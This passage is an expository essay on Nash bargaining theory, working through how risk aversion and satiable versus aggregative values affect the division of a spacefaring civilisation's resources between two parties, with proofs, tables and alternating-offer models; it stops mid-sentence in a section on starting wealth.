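# Risk aversion and satiable values in bargaining over the resources of the cosmos

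## Two kinds of values and the problem of dividing resources between them

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who would all gain from some agreement but disagree about which one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the theory its modern form by showing that only one outcome satisfies a few conditions on a reasonable agreement. His solution has the counterintuitive consequence that a party that values each additional unit of resources less than the last receives fewer units than a party that values every unit equally.

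Suppose two groups must agree on how to divide all the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could reach. Members of group A want every reachable galaxy full of lives worth living. Members of group B want good, long lives for themselves and the people close to them, which would take only a few star systems. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, puts the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020) estimates that the reachable stars could provide habitats for roughly 10^35 human lives. B could get nearly everything it wants from a tiny fraction of these resources, while A would value the last galaxy as much as the first.

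### Satiable and aggregative values

Values are satiable when a limited amount of resources fulfils them nearly or wholly, so that more adds little or nothing. They are aggregative when they add up good things without limit, so that twice the resources are about twice as good. Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) draws much the same distinction. Its example of a theory that is not "resource-satiable" is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the goodness of the world is the sum of the happiness in it. On this theory, one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion happy minds already exist. Bostrom thinks parts of ordinary human values are highly satiable.

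Bostrom and colleagues illustrate satiability with an economic example. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay every person alive an income of $40,000 a year. They argue that it could matter enormously whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1% of its income to the world's poor or nothing, but less whether it gives 0.1% or 10%. Their argument concerns values that meet no direct opposition and compete with other values only for scarce resources. A simple division between A and B also assumes that neither group minds what the other does with its share. Someone who would be content with one solar system but could not bear the thought of cruelty anywhere in the universe does not fit this model.

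People whose own wants are satiable can still hold aggregative values. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom remarked that the cosmic endowment leaves plenty to go around. *Superintelligence 25*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, replies that if each individual soon has enough, an aggregative consequentialist will want to create more individuals until there is no longer plenty.

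Moorhouse and MacAskill use a related distinction between bounded views of value, on which no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of goodness, and unbounded views, on which there is no such limit. The unbounded view they find most plausible is linear in resources, as in total utilitarianism. The two kinds of view differ greatly on the value of what they call a common-sense utopia, a flourishing society that never leaves the solar system. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, MacAskill's illustrative scores for this society are 0.8 on the bounded views and 0.0001 on the unbounded one. On a linear view, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible.

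Bounded values need not be satiable in practice. If the ceiling applies to the goodness of the entire universe, and the universe is vast and already home to many civilisations, then anything humanity does changes the total only minutely. Even a curved value function is almost linear over such small changes, so a person with these values would bargain much as a total utilitarian does. Values are satiable in practice when the resources being divided could bring them close to their ceiling. Conversely, unbounded values can behave more like satiable ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that utilitarians who aimed to maximise the chance of producing infinite value would pursue the likeliest routes first and then less likely ones, so extra resources would bring them diminishing returns.

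### Utility, concavity and risk

A utility function assigns a number to each amount of resources, with higher numbers for amounts the party prefers. Three simple functions cover most cases of interest. In each, x is the party's fraction of all the resources in dispute, and utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole. A linear party has utility x. A party whose utility flattens slowly might have utility equal to the square root of x. A party whose utility flattens early might gain steadily until it holds 1% of the total, then gain nothing more.

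| Resources held | Linear utility | Slowly flattening utility | Soon-flat utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A function that rises at a falling rate, such as the square root, is concave. Satiable values give an extreme kind of concave function, but concavity alone does not make values satiable. The square root never levels off, so a party with that function would still value another galaxy after its billionth.

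Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability, and concavity is the same thing as risk aversion. Bostrom (2024) supposes, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, that most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. Both options yield one galaxy on average, so a party with linear utility is indifferent between them. If utility is instead the square root of the number of galaxies, the sure option has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1% of 10, or 0.1. A party with this utility function would find a sure hundredth of a galaxy exactly as good as the gamble, because the square root of 0.01 is also 0.1. That sure amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent.

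The same result holds for any concave utility curve, not just the square root. The average utility of a gamble between two amounts lies on the straight line that joins two points of the curve, and a concave curve runs above that line, so the party prefers the sure average amount to the gamble. Conversely, if a party prefers the sure average to every such gamble, its utility curve must be concave. Bostrom and colleagues likewise infer risk aversion about wealth from its diminishing marginal utility. They suggest that power works similarly, in that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives.

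Some philosophers deny that risk aversion is the same as placing less value on each additional resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. It seems possible to value each galaxy equally and still dislike gambling with galaxies, but expected utility theory can describe such a person only with a curved utility function. Nash's argument relies on that theory from its first page, so within his framework both traits have the same effect on the bargain.

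### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash considered two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, that they have equal bargaining skill and that each knows the other's preferences in full. He described each possible agreement only by its utility to each party, so the bargaining problem becomes a set of feasible utility pairs in the plane. The set is convex, because the parties can choose between any two agreements by lottery and so reach any point on the line between them. The problem also includes a disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities the parties get if they fail to agree.

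Nash asked which feasible pair two such people would settle on, and he imposed four conditions on the answer. Efficiency rules out an agreement if another would be better for both. Symmetry requires equal gains if swapping the parties leaves the set of feasible pairs unchanged. Independence requires that if the parties would choose an agreement from a set, they would also choose it from any subset that contains it. Invariance requires that the agreement stay the same if one multiplies a person's utility function by a positive number or adds a constant to it, because the new function represents that person's choices equally well. Nash built invariance into his idea of utility instead of including it in his numbered assumptions.

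Only one rule meets all four conditions. With u for the utility that a party gets from an agreement and d for its utility at the disagreement point, the parties choose the feasible agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

To prove this, we set the disagreement point at zero and find the feasible pair of utilities with the largest product. Invariance lets us rescale both utilities so that this pair is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a small step towards it from (1, 1) would give a product above the maximum of 1, and a weighted coin toss between the two pairs would make that step feasible. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the two utilities add up to 2. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). The real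 set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the parties choose it there too.

Nash's own example has two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions. The product of their gains in utility is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These gains don't show that Bill got a better deal than Jack, because the units of Jack's utility are arbitrary. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would raise his gain to 10 and the product to 120, but the same swap would still give the largest product.

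Dividing the cosmos is simplest when both parties' utilities are linear in resources and neither gets anything without an agreement. If B's share is y, then A's utility is 1 − y and B's is y. The product y(1 − y) is largest at y = 0.5, so each party gets half. Nash likewise found that two bargainers make equal profits when utility is linear in money for both. A party with a better fallback gets a larger share. If A could secure a fifth of the resources without B's consent, the product would be (0.8 − y)y, which is largest at y = 0.4, so A would get 60%.

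### What the solution leaves out

A cannot get more than half by arguing that each galaxy in its hands would hold a trillion times as many happy lives as B would ever put there. Multiplying A's utility by a trillion multiplies the product of the two utilities by a trillion at every possible division, so the product still peaks at an even split. B likewise gains nothing by insisting that it cares more deeply. The general reason, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, is that in this kind of utility theory the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, and comparing it with another agent's preferences requires additional structure. Nash's conditions do not provide that structure. Shulman and Bostrom also see a drawback in methods that try to give every agent an equal say on the basis of preferences alone,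 because a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind.

Yet the solution depends on more than how each party ranks the outcomes. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives the example of two people who both prefer more cake to less. They rank the possible slices identically, so if only rankings mattered, they could get unequal slices only if they differed in what they would get without an agreement. In Nash's theory, the shape of their utility functions can also lead to unequal slices. Rescaling B's utility function doesn't change how much B's first galaxy is worth to B compared with B's hundredth. When the fallbacks are equal, only a difference in curvature can make the division unequal.

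A party can receive a smaller share of the galaxies without being worse off. A party's share is the fraction of the disputed resources it receives, and its fulfilment is its utility as a fraction of the utility it would have with all of them. The two are equal for a linear party, but the soon-flat party in the table reaches complete fulfilment with a share of 1%, so it would lose nothing if the other 99% went elsewhere.

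Shulman and Bostrom describe a division with an even wider gap. They imagine digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can, and a policy that gives these minds 99.99% of all resources and humanity 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that, because the future could be so rich, it may be at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything from an ordinary human point of view. Out of 20 billion galaxies, humanity's share would be 2 million.

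Fulfilment does not depend on the choice of units, because it compares a party's utility with that party's maximum. But treating 90% fulfilment for B as equal to 90% for A is an ethical judgement that does not follow from Nash's conditions. Some rival rules of division start from such a comparison. Nash's rule may give B only a small fraction of the galaxies, and how soon B's utility curve levels off determines whether that fraction provides most of what B wanted or leaves it with a real loss.

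## Why the party with the more concave utility gets the smaller share

If B's utility function becomes more concave while everything else about the bargain stays the same, the Nash solution gives A at least as much as before. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved this in *Risk Aversion and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1981), after Kannai (1977) and Roth (1979) had published earlier versions. Volij and Winter's *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) ranks it among the results that writers on bargaining quote most often, partly because it seems so intuitive. Nash's theory contains no breakdowns, and the division it selects exposes neither party to risk, so the theory itself doesn't support the intuition that a cautious negotiator will settle for less to avoid a breakdown. The mathematical argument for the result is short, but explaining why real negotiators would behave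 this way requires models of how they exchange offers and threats.

### The theorem

B's utility function u becomes more concave when we apply to it a second function k that rises at a falling rate, so that B's utility from a share y becomes k(u(y)). If B starts out linear and k is the square root, B's new utility is the square root of y. Applying the square root again gives the fourth root. Each step makes B more risk averse, because it lowers B's certainty equivalent for any gamble, which is the smallest certain share B would accept instead. In place of a coin toss between all the resources and none, B would accept as little as half of them with linear utility, a quarter with square-root utility, and a sixteenth with fourth-root utility. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) lists the concave transform and the lower certainty equivalent among three equivalent definitions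 of greater risk aversion.

Suppose A and B bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and B's utility function is replaced by a concave transform of it. At the new Nash solution, A's utility is at least as high as before, and it is higher if the transform is strictly concave. The theorem is about A's utility because A's utility function hasn't changed. B's old and new utilities come from different functions, so they can't be compared within Nash's framework, but B's share of the resources can only fall or stay the same.

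The theorem applies only to outcomes without risk, such as fixed shares of the galaxies. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement.

### The proof

Suppose each party gets nothing and has zero utility if they don't reach an agreement. If B's share is y, B's utility is u(y) and A's is v(1 − y). The Nash solution is the y that maximises the product u(y)v(1 − y).

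Consider moving a sliver of resources from B to A. B's utility falls by some percentage and A's rises by some percentage. If A's percentage gain is larger than B's percentage loss, the product goes up, so the original division was not the Nash solution. If it is smaller, moving a sliver the other way would raise the product. At the solution the two percentages are therefore equal:

u′(y) / u(y) = v′(1 − y) / v(1 − y).

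Here u′ and v′ are marginal utilities, the rates at which utility rises with resources. Each side of the equation is a party's marginal utility divided by the utility it has gained from the agreement. This ratio doesn't depend on the units of utility, as Nash's invariance condition requires.

Only one division satisfies the equation, because the left side falls and the right side rises as y increases. The left side falls because B's utility grows while its marginal utility shrinks or stays constant. The right side rises because A's share shrinks.

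If we replace u by k(u), with units chosen so that k(0) = 0, B's marginal utility becomes k′(u) × u′ and its ratio becomes k′(u) × u′ / k(u). Because k is concave and k(0) = 0, its average slope up to u, k(u)/u, is at least its slope at u, k′(u). So k′(u)/k(u) is at most 1/u, and B's new ratio is at most its old ratio, u′/u. At the old division, B's ratio has fallen while A's is unchanged, so moving resources from B to A raises the product. As resources move, B's ratio rises and A's falls until they are equal at a smaller y.

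If both parties have linear utility, each gets half and each ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so gaining or losing 1% of all the resources would change either party's utility by 2%. If B's utility is instead the square root of its share y, its ratio is 1/(2y), or 1 at an even split. Moving 1% of all the resources from B to A would then lower B's utility by about 1% and raise A's by 2%. Such transfers keep raising the product until B's share is one third. Both ratios are then 1.5, and the product has risen from 0.354 to 0.385.

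### Elasticity

Rausser and Simon put the condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a party's utility rises when its share grows by 1%. For B this is y × u′(y) / u(y). A linear party has an elasticity of 1 at every share, since 1% more resources give it 1% more utility. If a party's utility is concave and equals zero when its share is zero, its elasticity can't be above 1. Rausser and Simon show that replacing B with another bargainer leaves A worse off exactly when the newcomer's elasticity is higher than B's at the division A and B would have reached.

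In the same terms, the equation for the Nash solution becomes

y / (1 − y) = (B's elasticity) / (A's elasticity).

The parties divide the resources in proportion to their elasticities at the solution. If A's utility is linear and B's elasticity there is 0.5, A gets twice as much as B.

Two utility curves can look similar and still lead to different divisions. For example, half the resources provide 71% of full utility on the square root of y and 73% on the exponential curve 1 − e^(−2y), scaled to reach 1 when y = 1. Yet against a linear A, a party with the square-root curve gets 33% of the resources, while one with the exponential curve gets 40%. This is because the curves differ at small shares, where the first 5% of the resources provide 22% of full utility on the square-root curve but only 11% on the exponential one. A party that gets much of what it wants from its first few galaxies has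 a lot to lose even when its share is small, and comparatively little to gain by asking for more.

### Fear of ruin

The ratio in the proof also has a meaning when turned upside down. Kurz and Aumann (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, studied how a majority would set taxes when every citizen keeps some protection against arbitrary expropriation, and they introduced u/u′ as a measure of a person's attitude to risking a fortune. They called it the fear of ruin. Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, explain it through insurance. Suppose that someone faces a small probability p of losing everything. The most they would pay to remove this risk is approximately

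p × u/u′.

A party's fear of ruin grows with its wealth because a richer party has more to lose and, if risk averse, values each unit paid in premiums less. The fear of ruin equals the party's holdings if its utility is linear and twice its holdings if it has square-root utility.

The Nash solution gives both parties the same fear of ruin. If A has linear utility, B has square-root utility, and they divide the 20 billion galaxies within humanity's reach, A gets about 13.3 billion galaxies and B about 6.7 billion. To avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, each would give up about 13.3 million galaxies, although B holds only half as many as A. At an even split, B would give up twice as many galaxies as A for the same protection.

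Foncel and Treich use fear of ruin to explain the bargaining result. At each stage of a negotiation, a party can hold out for a little more at the risk of losing everything it has gained so far. The greater its fear of ruin, the less willing it is to take that gamble, and the sooner it concedes.

Having more fear of ruin is a weaker condition than being more risk averse. One party has more fear of ruin than another at every level of wealth if k(x)/x never rises as x grows, where k is the transform that turns the second party's utility into the first's. Every concave transform that starts at zero meets this condition, and so do some that curve upwards over part of their range. The proof above used concavity only to obtain this condition. A party can therefore be less risk averse than its rival about some gambles and still be in the weaker position, provided it has more fear of ruin.

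Fear of ruin can make a party compete harder in other kinds of contest. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, bidders with more fear of ruin bid more, because a higher bid reduces the chance of leaving with nothing. Foncel and Treich also discuss a conflict in which two sides divide their resources between production and arms, and the winner takes the whole prize. The side with more fear of ruin invests more in arms and, if the prize depends on both sides' remaining resources in the same way, is more likely to win. B's caution could therefore leave it with fewer galaxies if the parties negotiate, and lead it to arm more heavily if they don't.

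### Power functions and bargaining weights

The arithmetic is simplest when B's utility is y^a, with a between 0 and 1. The square root is the case a = 1/2, and smaller values of a give curves that rise faster at first and flatten more. The elasticity of this function is a at every share. If A is linear, the ratio of B's share to A's is therefore a to 1, and

B's share = a / (1 + a).

B gets one third of the resources when a = 1/2 and 9.1% when a = 0.1. If A's utility is also a power function, with exponent b, B's share is a/(a + b). Two parties with square-root utility therefore split the resources evenly, and a party gets less than half only if its utility is more concave than its opponent's.

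The effect of concavity also depends on what each party would get if they failed to agree. If A were guaranteed a fifth of the resources, B would get 40% with linear utility, as before, but 26.7% with square-root utility. If B were the one with the guaranteed fifth, it would get 60% with linear utility and 55.6% with square-root utility. Concavity lowers B's share by nearly 17 percentage points when neither party has a fallback, but by only 4.4 points when B is guaranteed a fifth. B is then bargaining only over utility above its fallback, and its utility curve is closer to a straight line over that range.

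So far both parties have counted equally. Dropping Nash's symmetry condition allows a weighted version of his solution, which maximises

(u_A − d_A)^α × (u_B − d_B)^β,

where α and β are the parties' weights. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, treat such weights as a measure of bargaining power. When A is linear, B's utility is y^a and neither has a fallback, the expression becomes (1 − y)^α × y^(aβ), and B's share is aβ/(α + aβ). B gets half if aβ = α. With a = 1/2, it needs twice A's weight.

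| Exponent a | B's certainty equivalent for a coin toss between everything and nothing | B's share with equal weights | B's weight, relative to A's, needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33.3% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 10 |

As a falls, B's share falls much more slowly than its certainty equivalent. A party with a = 0.1 would trade a 50% chance of getting all the resources for a guaranteed thousandth of them, but it can expect to get about a tenth by bargaining.

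The exponent and the weight enter the formula only as the product aβ, so an observer who sees B get a one-third share can't tell whether B has square-root utility and the same bargaining power as A, or linear utility and half of A's power. A critic of the division may judge the two cases very differently, since B gets less because of what it wants in the first case and because of its weaker position in the second.

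### Concessions

Twenty years before Nash's paper, the economist Frederik Zeuthen described how two sides might close the gap between their demands. Each side works out the greatest risk of breakdown it would accept rather than agree to the other's latest proposal, and the side that would accept less risk makes the next concession. The game theorist John Harsanyi later connected this rule with Nash's solution.

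Suppose that A is linear and B has square-root utility. A offers B 30% of the resources, and B asks for 50%. If A gives in, it gets 0.5. If it holds out, it gets 0.7 when B gives in and nothing when the talks fail. A would therefore hold out as long as it thought the risk of failure was below

(0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 = 0.29.

B's utility is 0.548 if it accepts A's offer and 0.707 if it gets what it asked for, so the greatest risk that B would bear is

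(0.707 − 0.548) / 0.707 = 0.23.

B's limit is lower, so B concedes. If B's utility were linear, its limit would be (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.40, and A would have to concede instead. The proposals are the same in both cases, but under square-root utility A's offer already gives B more than three quarters of the utility of B's own demand.

B must now lower its demand far enough that A has to make the next concession. Asking for 40% isn't enough, because A's limit would still be higher. If B asks for 36%, the limits are 0.086 for A and 0.087 for B, so A has to improve its offer. If A then offers 32%, B must move again, perhaps to 34%. The proposals approach one third from both sides.

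Zeuthen's rule leads to the Nash solution because it compares Nash products, the product of the two parties' utilities under each proposal. B's risk limit is lower than A's exactly when this product is smaller under B's proposal than under A's. In the opening round the product is 0.354 for B's proposal and 0.383 for A's, so B concedes first. The party whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, so the process can stop only at the division with the largest product. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, value the model because it connects a description of each party's behaviour to Nash's abstract conditions.

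It is less clear whether rational parties would follow Zeuthen's rule. In a simplified version of Harsanyi's model, both sides announce demands, and if these are incompatible, they simultaneously decide whether to concede or hold out. Binmore and colleagues point out that this second stage has three equilibria: one in which A gives way, one in which B does, and one in which each side chooses at random. Self-interest alone doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which A, who could bear more risk, gives way. Harsanyi needed further principles of rationality, partly cooperative in spirit, to single out the equilibrium that the rule recommends.

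### Alternating offers under a risk of breakdown

Rubinstein (1982) found a model that needs no such principles. A and B take turns proposing a division. The other party either accepts, ending the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer after a short interval. There is no limit on the number of rounds, and neither party is bound by its earlier offers. For the parties to reach any agreement, refusing must have some disadvantage for them. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky 1986) compares a version of the game in which each refusal risks ending the talks for good with one in which the parties are impatient.

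The model excludes empty threats. If A could bind itself to reject anything below 80%, B could do no better than take 20%, and similar commitments could support any other division. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often bargainers can make such binding commitments. They therefore require each party's strategy to serve that party's interests at every stage of the game, including stages the parties never reach.

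Take the risk of breakdown first, and let it be p after every refusal. Write y_A for B's share when A makes the proposal and y_B for B's share when B makes it. A proposer offers the other party just enough to make refusing pointless, namely the utility it would expect from refusing and then making its own proposal:

u(y_A) = (1 − p) × u(y_B)

v(1 − y_B) = (1 − p) × v(1 − y_A).

Multiply the first equation by v(1 − y_A) and the second by u(y_B). The right-hand sides are now the same, so the left-hand sides are equal:

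u(y_A) × v(1 − y_A) = u(y_B) × v(1 − y_B).

Both proposals have the same Nash product. One gives B less than the Nash solution would, and the other gives B more. As p approaches zero, the proposals move together, and they can meet only at the peak between them, which is the Nash solution.

When A has linear utility, B has square-root utility and the risk of breakdown is 10%, B gets 29.9% of the resources if A makes the first proposal and 36.9% if B does. At a 1% risk, the figures are 33.0% and 33.7%. As the risk shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, but B's concavity still leaves it with about a third. The effect of concavity remains because a smaller risk also makes each party willing to refuse an offer for a smaller improvement. The gain at stake in each round therefore shrinks along with the risk, and B stays just as reluctant to refuse, relative to A.

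In the alternating-offers model, the players agree on the first proposal in equilibrium, so negotiations never break down. But the risk of breakdown still determines the terms, which partly explains why attitudes to risk affect a riskless division. Roth had called the danger in such cases strategic risk and attributed it to each player's uncertainty about what the other would do. Volij and Winter object that the probabilities behind this uncertainty are not part of Nash's model, so their influence on the outcome is doubtful. The alternating-offers model answers this objection by including the probability of breakdown in the game, but only for one particular bargaining procedure.

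### Alternating offers between impatient parties

In the second version, talks never break down, but each party prefers an agreement now to the same agreement later. Suppose B's utility from getting a share y after t rounds is u(y) × δ^t, where δ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If both parties' utilities are linear in resources, the more patient party gets more. As the interval between offers shrinks, their shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. A party with a discount rate of 1% a year would get two thirds against a party with a rate of 2%.

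Here the function u describes how B trades a larger share against a longer wait, rather than B's attitude to gambles. The choice of u is partly a matter of convention. If B values a share y after t rounds at √y × δ^t, squaring gives y × δ^(2t), which ranks every combination of share and delay in the same order. B with square-root utility therefore bargains in the same way as B with linear utility and a discount rate about twice as high. When the intervals between rounds are short, the outcome is a weighted Nash solution in which each party's weight is the inverse of its discount rate.

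If A and B discount at the same rate, a B with square-root utility again gets one third. But greater patience can compensate for concavity. If B's discount rate were half of A's, B would have twice the weight and get half the resources. Patience can't help B in the breakdown version, because the parties there don't care about time. So whether modest wants reduce a party's share depends partly on whether the two sides agree because they are impatient or because talks might break down.

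Real negotiators may face both impatience and the risk that talks break down. Binmore and colleagues combine the two by giving each party a weight of 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is its discount rate and λ is the rate at which talks break down. If two parties with linear utility have discount rates of 1% and 2% a year and there is no risk of breakdown, the more patient party gets 66.7%. If talks also break down at a rate of 10% a year and leave both parties with nothing, its share is only 52.2%. As the risk of breakdown grows, the weights approach equality and the bargain approaches the one Nash described.

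According to the survey, the effect of a fallback also depends on whether a party receives it when talks collapse by accident or only by choosing to leave. In the earlier example, A could secure a fifth of the resources without B's consent, which raised its share from 50% to 60%. In the alternating-offers model, this holds if A would receive the fifth whenever talks collapsed by accident. If A could get it only by choosing to leave, and both parties had linear utility and were equally patient, the division would stay even. A would rather have half than a fifth, so its threat to leave would not be credible. If A could get 60% by leaving, the threat would be credible, and B would concede exactly 60% to keep A from leaving.

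### Demands that can cause a breakdown

The parties agree immediately in all these alternating-offers examples. In other models, negotiations may actually fail, and caution is a disadvantage there too.

In 1953, Nash proposed a bargaining game in which both parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their fallbacks. Every efficient division that both parties prefer to their fallbacks is an equilibrium of this game, so Nash added a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible. Each party must then weigh a slightly larger demand against a slightly greater chance of losing what it asked for. Fear of ruin measures a party's reluctance to take this gamble. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which the parties have some chance of agreeing converge on the Nash solution.

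*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) presents a model in which each party chooses how tough to be. Toughness increases a party's share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to fail. In the basic example, a party's share is its fraction of the total toughness, and the probability of breakdown is the total toughness divided by 12. Two parties with identical linear utility each choose a toughness of 3, so the talks fail half the time and otherwise end in an even split. Neither can keep a larger share, because the party with more has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. Under other assumptions about breakdown, the chance of failure is close to zero and the split is still even.

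Rasmusen proves that the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share. In one numerical example, a party with the exponential utility curve described above faces an opponent whose utility is almost linear. The first party chooses a toughness of 2.33 and the second 2.95, which leaves the first with 44% of the resources. The more risk-averse party is less tough because it fears a breakdown, and its opponent can take advantage of that restraint.

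Rasmusen regards this as a different effect from the one in Nash's theory, which comes entirely from the shape of the utility function and involves no danger to anyone. For the same utility function, Nash's solution would give the risk-averse party 40% of the resources, so concavity reduces its share by about 10 percentage points there, compared with about 6 in Rasmusen's example.

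## How much a satiable party loses in resources and in value

How much B loses by getting the smaller share depends on where its utility curve flattens and how sharply. In the examples below, A has linear utility, so its fulfilment equals its share. Unless stated otherwise, the parties have equal weight and get nothing without an agreement.

Under these assumptions, B's fulfilment can't fall below 50%, whatever the shape of its curve. If both utilities are rescaled so that Nash's solution is (1, 1), as in the proof that the solution is unique, no feasible pair adds up to more than 2. Either party can therefore get at most 2 if the other is no worse off than at the disagreement point, so the 1 that each receives is at least half of its maximum. For A, this means at least half of the resources, but B may reach half of its maximum utility, or nearly all of it, with far less than half of the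 resources.

### Gradual satiation

Suppose that B's utility from a share y is 1 − e^(−ky). The curve rises steeply at first and then approaches a ceiling of 1, and a larger k makes it level off sooner. With k = 100, B is half satisfied when it holds 0.69% of the resources. At the Nash solution, each party's marginal utility is the same fraction of its utility, so

k / (e^(ky) − 1) = 1 / (1 − y), or e^(ky) = 1 + k(1 − y).

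Solving this numerically gives B's share.

| k | Resources that would half satisfy B | B's share | B's fulfilment | B's fulfilment with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 30% | 78% | 92% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 21.8% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 4.6% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

For large k, the unmet part of B's wants is about 1/k. B's share of the resources also shrinks as k grows, but more slowly than its needs. B gets about three times the amount that would half satisfy it when k = 10, and about ten times the corresponding amount when k = 1,000. A party with small needs can get a generous multiple of them because A, which holds nearly everything, loses only a tiny percentage of its utility by giving up a little more.

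Compared with an even split, B loses the most fulfilment when its wants are moderate. The loss peaks at about 14 percentage points near k = 5, where B could still have made good use of the resources that went to A. At k = 1,000, B gives up almost half of the cosmos but loses a tenth of a percentage point of fulfilment.

### Needs of a fixed size

Some wants can be fully satisfied by a definite amount of resources. Suppose B's utility rises in a straight line until it holds a fraction c of the resources and then stays flat. Below c, both parties' utilities are linear, and their product rises until B has half. Above c, giving B more resources only makes A worse off. B therefore gets c if c is below one half, and one half otherwise. If B needs 1% of the resources, it gets 1% and is fully satisfied. If it needs 80%, it gets 50% and is 62.5% satisfied.

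In this case, B doesn't lose any resources it could have used by having modest wants. B is risk averse about gambles that might take it past its cap, but up to the cap, a 1% increase in its share raises its utility by 1%, just as it would for A. A party is weakened in Nash's bargain when its utility curve starts to flatten before it has what it needs.

The same division arises in bankruptcy, where creditors' claims exceed a firm's assets. In *The Bankruptcy Problem*, Dagan and Volij (1993) turned such problems into bargaining problems and derived long-established rules for dividing the assets from well-known bargaining solutions. Nash's solution yields the constrained equal awards rule. *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems* (2026) describes this rule as dividing the assets equally but giving no claimant more than its claim. Dividing them in proportion to claims would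 give less to a claimant with a modest claim. If B claimed half of the resources and A claimed all of them, B would get one third under the proportional rule and one half under constrained equal awards.

*Strategic justification in claims problems* (Hagiwara and Hanato 2019) describes a game that leads self-interested claimants to the constrained equal awards rule. With two claimants, each proposes a division, and either can swap the two portions. If the proposals match, the game ends. If they don't, the claimants try again one round later, when any agreement is worth slightly less to both. In the only equilibrium outcome, they agree on the constrained equal awards division in the first round, and neither would gain by swapping. For example, if B can use only 1% of the resources, A wouldn't want to trade its 99% for B's 1%, and B would have no use for the extra resources.

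A need may also be all or nothing, as when a project is worthless unless B can complete it. If the project takes no more than half of the resources, B gets the full amount. If it takes more, Nash's solution gives B only a chance of getting it. For a project that needs 80% of the resources, the solution is a lottery in which B gets the 80% with a probability of 62.5%, and A gets everything otherwise. B's average share is 50% and its expected fulfilment is 62.5%, the same as for a party whose utility rises steadily up to a cap of 80%. The two cases agree because a lottery between nothing and 80% gives B the same expected utility that the other party would get from a certain share equal to the lottery's average.

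A sure division would favour B. If B got less than 80%, its utility and therefore the Nash product would be zero, so the best sure division gives B 80% and A only 20%. Whether a fair settlement should need a lottery here is debatable. Under expected utility theory, a lottery can't be better than both of its possible results, yet this lottery has a Nash product of 0.31, compared with 0.20 if B gets its 80% and zero if A gets everything. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) examines what it would mean for a bargaining solution to treat risk rationally, and proves that two weak axioms about risk, together with standard bargaining axioms, lead to a rule that adds the parties' rescaled utilities instead of multiplying them.

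### Utility that slows but never levels off

If B has square-root utility, it gets a third of the resources, as the last section showed. Its fulfilment is then only 58%, compared with 71% under an even split. B would have valued the other two thirds of the galaxies a good deal, so in this case the smaller share is a real loss.

More sharply curved power functions narrow the gap slowly. If B's utility is the tenth root of its share, it gets 9.1% of the resources and reaches 79% fulfilment. The exponential party with k = 100 gets half that share but reaches 99%. Both parties are very risk averse, and an observer who knew only that each had accepted a small share couldn't tell which was nearly fulfilled.

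### Starting wealth

B may already own resources that it will keep whether or not the parties agree. Suppose it has logarithmic utility, so that doubling its total holdings always adds the same amount of utility. If it owns w, measured as a fraction of the disputed resources, a share y raises its utility by ln(1 + y/w). The Nash solution then satisfies

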